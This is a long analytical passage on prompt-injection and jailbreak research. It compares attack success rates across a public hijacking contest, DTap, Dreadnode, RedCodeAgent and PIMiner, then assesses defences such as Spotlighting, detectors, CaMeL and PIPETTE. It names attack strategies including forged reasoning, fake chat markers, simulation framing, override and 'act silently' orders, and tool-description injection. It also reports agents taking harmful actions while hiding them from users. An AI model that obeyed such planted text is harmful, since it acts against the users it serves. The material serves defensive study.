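Twenty tries per strategy are too few to measure a success rate of a few per cent precisely. A public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI provides a much larger sample. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack AI agents with planted text, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

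### What counted as a success

The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used ordinary tools such as email, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had a user's task, one place for the attacker's text, and a harmful action close to the task. For example, while an agent was sorting a user's email, the attacker had to get it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

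Contestants had more information than most real attackers. They saw the conversation so far and knew which tool call they needed the agent to make. The agent always read their text, so the contest didn't measure how often an agent would retrieve it.

Two judges decided whether an attack succeeded: a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model that scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it kept the attack hidden from the user. Each score had to clear a threshold of 7. Both judges applied in 32 scenarios, only the program in seven, and only the language model in two, so a success usually meant that the agent had taken the harmful action and hidden the attack from the user.

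Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR, at 0.5% per attempt, compared with 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But when an attack got Opus to take the harmful action, the reply passed the second judge only 23.7% of the time, compared with 41.9% for Haiku. Dividing the ASRs by these shares suggests that Opus took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and Haiku in about 3%, so the relative gap between them is much smaller if the attack doesn't have to be hidden.

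Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5%. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus were most vulnerable when operating a screen, with attack success rates of 16.2% and 1.1%, respectively.

The rates also depend on the denominator. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The overall success rate is 12.8% of submitted attempts, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, which may not be how people use them.

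### Personas and simulations among 27 strategies

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. The table lists eight of them, with success rates per attempt.

| Rank | Strategy | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forging the agent's private reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| 4 | Faking the markers that separate messages | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| 7 | Presenting the task as a simulation, game or fiction | 9,263 | 3.7% |
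| 8 | Forging earlier user and assistant messages | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| 17 | Ordering the agent to ignore its rules | 50,086 | 3.4% |
| 20 | Overwriting the agent's persona | 13,783 | 3.3% |
| 24 | Ordering the agent to act silently | 119,485 | 3.0% |
| 27 | Appealing to emotions | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Persona overwriting ranked 20th of the 27 strategies, but its success rate was almost the same as the overall rate of 3.2%. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Emotional appeals had the lowest rate, with only about 18 successes.

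The one-point gap between forged reasoning and persona overwriting may not come from the strategies themselves, although it would be too large for chance if all attempts were independent and differed only in strategy. An average attempt carried four strategy labels, so a success with a persona, a fake system message and an order to act silently counts for all three. A weak strategy can look better because contestants often combined it with a strong one. Some contestants also used a favourite strategy many times, so a strategy's success rate partly depends on who used it and on which model. To measure what a persona adds, a tester would have to run the same attacks with and without it.

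Few-shot poisoning has no separate label. Forged messages are the closest match, but the contest's example uses them to fake the user's consent rather than to set a pattern through worked examples.

The most widely successful attack was a template written by one participant. It presented the attacker's text as the control panel of a simulation and described everything outside that text as simulated content. With small changes, it produced 63 successes in the team's collection, across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. These figures don't measure how reliably the template works, because a scenario counted after one success and the team doesn't report how many times the template failed.

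An agent could do well on AgentDojo and the other common benchmarks that leave out scenario framing, and still fall for this template.

### Why attacks on strong models transfer better

The team then took up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on every model. Success rates differed greatly depending on which model an attack had first succeeded against.

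| Model the attack first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% on a rerun | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that strong safety training leaves only deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions, and that other models share these weaknesses.

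The scenarios may explain part of the difference. Contestants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and those 13 were probably easier to attack on any model. The attacks on Qwen came from a wider range of scenarios, including many in which nobody beat Opus. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would separate the two explanations. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common.

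In the reruns, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may be more robust, but the comparison favours it because the collection includes 344 attacks that had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none that contestants had developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

### Direct and indirect attacks on the same agents

The contest covered only planted text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested the same agents against malicious users as well. The platform simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal, across 14 fields of work. In its 1,998 indirect tasks, a harmless user gives the agent a job and an outsider tampers with what the agent reads. In its 1,878 direct tasks, the user is the attacker. These are close to direct jailbreaks, except that the user may also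 tamper with tools and data.

A red-team agent wrote the attacks, revising each one up to ten times. The researchers kept attacks that had succeeded against an OpenAI agent running GPT-5.1, then replayed them unchanged on eight other combinations of model and agent software. A program checked the simulated services to see whether the harm had happened.

| Agent software and model | Indirect ASR per task | Direct ASR per task |
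|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |

Direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones on seven of the eight agents. Plain harmful requests hardly ever worked, so the attacks succeeded because of how they were constructed. But the direct and indirect tasks had different goals, and the direct ones typically took fewer steps. An agent that often fails long tasks will therefore look more resistant to indirect attacks. This probably helps explain the low success rate of indirect attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, which completed only 36.2% of harmless tasks.

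GPT-5.2 appears twice in the table. Moving it from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks by 20 percentage points and that of indirect attacks by 11. An agent's attack success rate therefore depends on the software running the model as well as on the model itself.

The comparison also varied by field. The next table shows some of the results for two agents.

| Field | Claude Code, indirect | Claude Code, direct | Google ADK, indirect | Google ADK, direct |
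|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.0% | 19.7% | 16.2% | 45.4% |
| Windows | 7.7% | 21.7% | 13.9% | 38.8% |
| File systems | 17.6% | 22.6% | 59.5% | 73.5% |
| Browser | 4.5% | 20.0% | 62.2% | 35.3% |
| Travel | 11.7% | 3.8% | 84.2% | 52.4% |
| Telecom | 49.5% | 23.5% | 54.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical | 51.7% | 75.1% | 49.1% | 62.7% |

In research, Windows and file systems, direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones on all eight agents. Results in other fields were less consistent. In telecom, indirect attacks succeeded about twice as often as direct ones on the two agents shown, but on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 they succeeded only 12.8% of the time, compared with 45.9% for direct attacks. The overall rates are plain averages across the 14 fields, so a different mix of fields could change which kind of attack has the higher success rate.

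### Emails, tool descriptions and combinations

Indirect attacks in DTap take several routes. An attacker can write an email or a web page, which Chen and colleagues call environment injection, or supply a tool with instructions hidden in its description. The rates below combine the direct and indirect tasks.

| Agent | User's prompt | Environment | Tool description | Environment and tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
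| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 49.3% | 22.2% | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% | 19.7% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 26.7% | 63.4% | 65.0% |

All three agents resisted attacks in emails and web pages better than attacks in tool descriptions. Agents may be more likely to follow a tool description because it arrives with the application's set-up. The environment column is a better guide to the risk from a stranger who can only send an email than the overall indirect rate, which also includes attackers with access to tools.

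Chen and colleagues conclude that combining routes often makes attacks stronger. Attacks that combined a tool description with an environment injection succeeded more often than those using the tool description alone on six of the eight agents, but much less often on the other two. On OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the rate was 39.6% with the combination and 63.8% without it. Each route had its own set of tasks, so these differences don't isolate the effect of combining routes.

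### Role play against Llama Scout

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, report a much higher rate for personas in direct jailbreaks. Their company, Dreadnode, ran its own red-team agent against Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, with 68 harmful or discriminatory goals. The agent combined three search methods with several ways of changing the prompt. Role play and a framing that put the model in a special educational mode each succeeded 100% of the time, while encoding the request succeeded 75% of the time.

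Without any of these changes, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, so the role-play wrapper added at most 20 points. The 80% figure isn't the success rate for plain requests, because the search methods still rewrote each prompt after a failure and may have introduced personas of their own.

The headline success rate of 85% is hard to interpret. It matches 573 recorded "findings" in 674 attacks, but the outcome counts list 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. Only 421 attacks got any compliance, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. Counting only the 401 jailbreaks, the success rate is 59.5%.

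Dheekonda and colleagues give rates of 96%, 100% and 100% for the three search methods, which also can't average to the headline rate of 85%. They may have counted goals in one place and attacks in the other. They don't explain how they counted successes for each prompt change, so the 100% for role play may also include refusals. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the answers, which is another possible source of error.

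The 674 attacks took 7,727 trials. If each attack stopped at its first jailbreak, the success rate per trial was about 5%. Reports of the same experiment could therefore give a success rate of about 5%, 59.5% or 85%.

### Fewer refusals without more successes

In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a prompt injection makes harmful requests more effective against OpenCodeInterpreter, an agent that writes and runs code. They placed a harmless programming question before each risky request and added text claiming that the earlier task was finished and its instructions no longer applied. All of this was in the user's own message, so the injection was direct.

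| Request | Harm achieved | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.4% | 18.5% | 27.0% |
| With injection wording | 53.3% | 13.5% | 33.3% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. With the injection wording, refusals fell by five points, but the agent didn't cause harm more often. It apparently failed at more of the tasks, perhaps because the extra text confused it. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted the injection wording as an improvement.

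The small drop in successes is probably noise, since Guo and colleagues report rates between 54.4% and 55.5% for plain requests in different comparisons. Five established jailbreak methods also did no better than plain requests on this agent, with success rates between 29% and 55%. Methods that help get forbidden text out of a chatbot may spoil instructions that an agent has to carry out exactly.

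Plain requests and four of the jailbreak methods together succeeded on 68.6% of the test cases, more than any one of them alone, because each method worked on some cases where the others failed. Guo and colleagues' red-team agent, which chose among methods and adapted its prompts, succeeded on 72.5%.

### What ten attempts can do

For independent attempts at the contest's highest rate, 8.5%, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

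$$1 - (1 - 0.085)^{10} \approx 59\%$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 10%. We can compare this with real results from the red-team agent PIMiner, because 21 of its test cases came from the same contest and it had up to ten attempts at each.

| Target model | Contestants' ASR per attempt | Predicted for ten independent tries | PIMiner's ASR per test case |
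|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | 76.2% (16 of 21) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 42.9% (9 of 21) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 4.8% (1 of 21) |

With its library and its revisions, PIMiner did much better than predicted on Sonnet. The match on Opus rests on a single success.

But PIMiner's results on Sonnet support the opposite conclusion. The first attempt succeeded in 6 of 21 cases (28.6%). At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 97% of cases. The actual figure was 43%, because the next nine attempts succeeded in only three more cases and the other 12 resisted all ten.

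The calculation fails because some cases are much harder than others. If case $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ on every attempt, and the average chance is $\bar{p}$, then

$$\text{average of } \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\leq\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

Extra attempts add no successes in cases that an earlier attempt already broke or that no attempt can break. If every case had an 8.5% chance of breaking per attempt, ten attempts would break 59% of the cases. If the chance were 17% in half of the cases and zero in the other half, the average would still be 8.5%, but ten attempts would break only 42%.

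The contest results for Opus show the same effect. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it, an average of roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding in every scenario, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Some of the shortfall may come from contestants dividing their attempts unevenly among scenarios.

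Repeating identical attacks gives similar evidence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five harmful actions, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The results would fit a test in which a fifth of the cases never succeed and each attempt at the others has a 71% chance.

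Revising an attack between rounds can raise the success rate faster than independent tries would, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. In DTap's tasks on customer records, the red-team agent had succeeded about 37% of the time after one round and more than 85% after three. Three independent tries at the first-round rate would have reached only 75%. The agent's results may be somewhat inflated, since the benchmark kept only goals for which it had found a working attack.

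### Why these rates can't be ranked

The studies' success rates measure different things, so we cannot conclude from them that role play is the strongest attack and planted text the weakest.

| Result | One unit in the denominator | Where the attacks came from | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, 3.2% | One attempt | Every contestant's attempts, including experiments | Harmful action, usually with the attack hidden |
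| DTap, 17.7–59.6% | One task, with one fixed attack | Attacks that had already beaten GPT-5.1 | Harm in the simulated service |
| Dreadnode, 85% | One attack, with about 11 trials on average | Prompts revised during the test | A finding, which could include a refusal |
| RedCodeAgent's injection test, 53.3% | One test case | One fixed wording | Code that ran and did the harm |

The way testers choose attacks can affect success rates more than any other difference. CAISI found that the strongest standard attack on AgentDojo hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Red-teamers then developed attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks they hadn't used during development. The model is old, but the same problem affects DTap, where attacks designed to beat GPT-5.1 may suit other GPT models better than Claude. DTap's rates measure how well the attacks transfer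 between models, and could be much higher if someone adapted the attacks to each agent.

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on whether the judge checks the agent's reply or its actions. Chen and colleagues often saw agents in OpenAI's and Google's software carry out a harmful action and then refuse. A judge that reads the reply would count this as a successful defence. If the action was a money transfer, a program that checks the account would count it as a successful attack. In the contest, an attack would usually count as a failure if the refusal revealed it, even though the harm was done.

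The 50 most active contestants also accounted for about 88% of activity, so the results mostly reflect what a few dozen people chose to try. Generally, 130 to 160 people attacked each model, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between that number and the success rate. However, the best contestants may not have spent equal time on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Opus about 12,000.

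An average also gives every success equal weight, however serious it is. CAISI's five actions ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. An agent that carried out only the ransom attack would have a lower average than one that carried out the other four, but it might do its owner more harm.

### Patterns that hold across the tests

Success rates varied more between target models than between labelled strategies. In the contest, the most vulnerable model had 17 times the success rate of the most robust one, while the best of the 27 strategies had less than three times the rate of the worst. Labels are a rough measure, so a carefully matched test might find larger differences between ways of constructing an attack. Such a test would also have to account for agent software, given how much GPT-5.2's results changed between OpenAI's software and OpenClaw.

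Claude models did relatively well in the contest, in the transfer tests and in DTap. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent against both direct and indirect attacks, but in their results indirect attacks succeeded less often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. Anthropic proposed the contest, and some of its staff are among the authors, though the organisers hid the models' names from contestants. These results apply only to the versions tested.

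In DTap, direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones overall, but which kind was stronger varied by field and agent. The advantage of attacks through tool descriptions over those through emails was more consistent, at least on the three agents compared above. This suggests that an attack's success depends on how it enters the context as well as on who the attacker is.

Personas did well in Dreadnode's direct jailbreaks and were unremarkable in the injection contest. Personas may mainly help against refusals, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to establish this. None of these studies measured few-shot poisoning separately, so its success rate can't be compared with the others.

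## Which defences answer which attacks

An attack on the email assistant has to get through several steps. Text enters the context, and the model attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions and complies or refuses. The application then delivers the answer or carries out a tool call. Most defences act on one of these steps, so they do little against attacks that don't depend on it.

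### Where each defence acts

Refusal training teaches the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. An output classifier checks the finished answer and can withhold it. Both look for harmful content, so they suit direct jailbreaks, where the text itself is harmful.

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model which instruction takes priority when, for example, one injected into a retrieved email conflicts with the system prompt. OpenAI, which developed the method, still calls robustness to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

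Other defences try to make the source of a text clearer to the model. Spotlighting uses markers and doesn't change the model's weights. StruQ and SecAlign do change the weights, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIPETTE*. StruQ trains the model to respond to a context containing an injection as it would without the injection. SecAlign trains it to prefer a response that serves the user over one that follows the injection.

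Injection detectors usually screen text before the model reads it. In tests by He and colleagues, the agent lost the whole email or document whenever one such detector, the classifier PromptGuard, flagged it.

The remaining defences limit what the agent can do, whatever its model decides. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its job requires. An application can also ask the user to confirm each consequential action. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, controls the whole sequence of actions. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of her inbox:

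1. A planning model sees her request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and shows her the result.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the meeting notes, the second model may try to follow it. But that model can't send anything, and the program has no step for sending.

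| Defence | Step it interrupts | Direct jailbreak | Persona | Indirect injection | False examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Deciding to comply | Main target | Helps if the request is harmful in itself | Helps if the planted request is harmful in itself | Little help without an explicit request |
| Output classifier | Delivering the answer | Main target | Catches harmful text in any role | Catches harmful text but not a tool call | Catches harmful answers but not wrong ones |
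| Instruction-hierarchy training | Ranking instructions | Little help if there is no other instruction to override | Helps if the role conflicts with the system prompt | Main target | Helps if the examples arrive with low authority |
| Spotlighting, StruQ, SecAlign | Attributing text to a source | No help, because the user wrote the text | Helps only if the persona is in retrieved text | Main target | Helps if the application treats the examples as data |
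| Injection detector | Entering the context | Needs a detector for jailbreaks | Catches familiar wording | Main target | Little help without an instruction to find |
| CaMeL, least privilege, confirmation | Carrying out an action | No help if the harm is in the text | Stops actions outside the limits | Stops actions outside the limits | Stops actions outside the limits but not wrong answers |

The entries are inferred from how each defence works rather than taken from a single test of all the combinations. Some defences are narrower: holding a model near its assistant role is aimed at persona attacks, and removing forged role tags is aimed at many-shot jailbreaks.

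### Why one defence can miss another attack

Refusal fully answers a direct jailbreak because the user's request is the harmful part. In an indirect injection, the user's request is legitimate and the planted instruction sits among information the agent needs. An assistant that stops at the first suspicious email protects the notes but doesn't summarise the inbox. He and colleagues point out that, to do both, the agent has to ignore the injection and still use the text around it.

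Different constructions also need different defences, and Damianakis and Psounis pair each of their six classes with a countermeasure. Data marking counters forged sources. Personas and other scenario framing call for training the model to behave the same in any frame and limiting the personas it may adopt. Data marking does not stop a persona that an employee types into the chat herself.

False examples fall into three of the classes, each with its own countermeasure. Hierarchy training counters plain pairs of inputs and outputs, marking counters forged turns of conversation, and output checks counter a pattern with an open slot. These pairings are based on reasoning about mechanisms, not on experiments. None of the three countermeasures would help the cinema whose example labels someone had changed, because the application itself presents those examples as a guide. The cinema would have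 to control who can edit them.

Even among indirect injections, a defence can stop one construction but miss another. He et al. ran fixed attacks against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in AgentDojo. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) per test case.

| What the planted text does | No defence | Spotlighting | PromptGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the agent to ignore earlier instructions | 25.2% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
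| Poses as a message from the user | 27.4% | 29.1% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Imitates the format of tool descriptions | 41.9% | 35.5% | 31.2% | 2.9% |
| Imitates the markers of a chat | 46.2% | 45.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

PromptGuard blocked every plain override but let through most attacks that imitated tool descriptions. Spotlighting barely affected attacks with imitation chat markers, perhaps because those markers imitate the kind of signal Spotlighting relies on. CaMeL's rates varied least, which makes sense because its design doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

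In *AutoPI* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and could choose any technique. When the attacker could use only one form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in 36%. The attacker with a free choice evidently hadn't explored that technique thoroughly. A model that survives a general test may therefore still be seriously vulnerable to one kind of attack.

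### When more attacks make a weaker model

Developers often retrain a model on the attacks their red team has found, which is called adversarial training. He et al. tested whether more successful attacks make better training data, using two automated attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of them, with 7,132 successful attacks in total, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%, with 4,282. The team then retrained a copy of the model on each set of successful attacks and tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried two kinds of retraining. In supervised training, the model imitates actions recorded in runs without an attack. In reinforcement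 learning, it gets a reward when it finishes the user's task and ignores the injection.

The table shows how many tasks, out of 40, the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The size of each training collection is in brackets.

| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (4,282) | 19 (7,132) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (1,671) | 11 (1,783) |
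| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 (1,671) | 8 (1,783) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 (4,282) | 5 (7,132) |

Retraining on the larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four set-ups. However, two of those three differences amount to only one or two tasks, and both come from Llama, where PISmith's collection was 7% larger. On Qwen, where the sizes differed substantially, the two kinds of retraining gave opposite results.

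The evidence that a larger collection can do worse therefore rests mainly on the 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. With 40 tasks, the true rates could plausibly be about 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, respectively, so even this gap could be partly chance. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't show how often attacks would succeed in everyday use.

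The Qwen model with 11 hijacked tasks also finished fewer ordinary tasks than the one with 19 (54.6% against 60.8%), so some of its apparent resistance may just be a lower ability to complete tasks.

### Repeated strategies

He et al. suggest that the attackers kept reusing a few strategies. An attacker that succeeds by claiming the user's task is already finished will keep collecting rewards by repeating that claim in other tasks. Both systems encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy their measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of variants of the same claim may learn to resist little beyond that claim.

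To test this explanation, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. Software then broke the descriptions down into a small dictionary of recurring strategies. A second model graded how well the dictionary explained unseen attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen, the score levelled off at about 0.20. The score for PISmith's attacks also stopped improving early, and sometimes fell.

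This supports the idea that both collections were repetitive. But if both were, repetition better explains why neither gave strong protection than why PISmith's gave less. The team also hasn't checked the grader against human judgments and doesn't claim to have found the only cause.

The team's own system, PIPETTE, rewards an attacker for new strategies. If $\Phi$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and $\text{ES}$ is the explanation score under the current dictionary, the extra reward is

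$$r = \Phi \cdot (1 - \text{ES})$$

A successful attack gets no bonus if known strategies fully explain it, and a bonus of 0.75 if its score is 0.25. The system rebuilds the dictionary regularly, so a new strategy stops getting a bonus once it becomes familiar.

PIPETTE collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen, more than either rival. After retraining on them, Qwen was still hijacked on eight tasks with reinforcement learning and on one with supervised training. Retraining on PIPETTE's attacks also gave the lowest counts on Llama, four and two respectively. So a large collection isn't harmful in itself, but its size is a poor predictor of how much protection it will give. The systems also sampled their attacks differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

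*AutoPI* cites a second result that suggests the same thing. When automated attacks clustered around two templates were added to a model's training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. In the PCAP fine-tuning experiment, Llama learned to refuse most fixed prompts, but nearly every revised attack still succeeded, which is also consistent with training that covers too narrow a range of attacks.

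### What defences cost in ordinary work

A defence can prevent hijacking by stopping the agent from doing anything, so its success rate means little unless we also know how often the agent still finishes the user's task. He et al. measured this both with and without an attack. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five fixed attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task finished during an attack | User's task finished without an attack |
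|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard, another detector | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

During an attack, the agent finished fewer tasks with either detector than with no defence, because it lost the information in every email or document the detector flagged. An outsider could exploit this to stop an agent from working without hijacking it. Both detectors look harmless if a tester measures ordinary work only when there is no attack. CaMeL, by contrast, can block legitimate tool calls that depend on what the agent reads during a task.

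Retraining can reduce task completion even more. Without an attack, the original Llama-3.1-8B finished 40.2% of tasks. Supervised training on the two older collections cut this to about 16%, and reinforcement learning to between 26% and 30%. The supervised models had fairly low hijack counts, but probably in part because they had learned to stop whenever a document contained anything like an order.

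PIPETTE tries to avoid this by training the agent to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. During training, the system scores individual words as well as the whole task. In a test with imitation chat markers, adding the checks raised the share of user tasks finished during an attack from 45.5% to 56.9% and lowered the attack success rate from 3.6% to 2.4%. Scoring individual words mainly helped with ordinary work, where the completion rate rose from 60.8% to 65.0%.

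These are the developers' own results, and the training and test benchmarks share tools for email, calendars and banking. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded against PIPETTE's models on up to four of the 40 tasks. Those attackers ran on a small model, so attackers using a stronger model might succeed more often.

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI also acknowledges that a model can look safer by doing less. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks and says the model now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of normal capability. Both claims are the company's own, and the failure rate is for an attacker whose methods the model was trained on.

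Asking for confirmation takes the user's time but does not make the model less capable. It protects the notes only if the employee reads the request before she approves it, and she may become less likely to read it the more often the assistant asks.

### Defences under adaptive attack

Many published defences have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and a method that repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, while adaptive attacks had success rates above 95%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that bypassed 12 defences and another that bypassed all eight it evaluated. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also say in *PIArena* that many defences seemed effective at first but later proved less robust.

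Checks outside the model have held up better than the model's own defences in at least one test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine set-ups in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are probably an easy case, though, because a developer can list exactly what the filter should block, which isn't possible for wrong answers or bad advice.

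### Can injection be solved?

When Willison named prompt injection, he hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, an NCSC technical director, argues that such a fix may never exist. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from everything before it. Training and marking can make the model more likely to respect the difference, but they don't guarantee that it will.

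He advises assuming that attackers will sometimes confuse the model and using ordinary software to limit the damage. He recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the meeting notes until it finished.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) takes a similar view of the risk, comparing injection to scams and calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI also says that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees, which hold every time, "challenging". For Atlas, a browser agent, it relies on repeated red-teaming and retraining, confirmations, and a mode that keeps the agent logged out of the user's accounts.

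OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) puts more weight on limiting damage. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker. Some customers will fool the worker, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can give. In ChatGPT, for example, when the application detects that the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either asks the user to approve the transfer or blocks it.

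Advocates of design-level guarantees reply that security doesn't have to depend on the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* proposes CaMeL, a system that restricts an agent's actions and the movement of data regardless of what the model does. If ordinary software enforces these restrictions correctly, an attacker can't get past them by writing more persuasive text.

The guarantee is narrower than the title suggests. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest designs of this kind protect only the flow of control and data, and the model remains as easy to confuse as before. A planted email could still make the inbox summary false, even if it couldn't make the assistant send anything. The 1.7% of attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the Qwen tests may include some that needed only actions the plan already allowed.

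Restrictions also have to cover every route an attacker could use. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends strict permissions, blocked outbound connections and keeping passwords where the agent can't reach them. In the company's own tests, blocking outbound connections slowed its red team, but testers could still persuade agents to reveal credentials in the chat.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI and the NCSC doubt that anyone can make a model immune to prompt injection, and CaMeL doesn't require an immune model. David C cites the CaMeL paper as an early example of the design work he recommends. The camps still disagree about how much useful work a system can do under CaMeL's restrictions. Summarising an inbox is easy under them, because the request alone determines the steps. A browser agent on an unfamiliar website has to choose its next click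 based on the page's content, so nobody can write the full plan in advance. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems where the remaining security risk is unacceptable.
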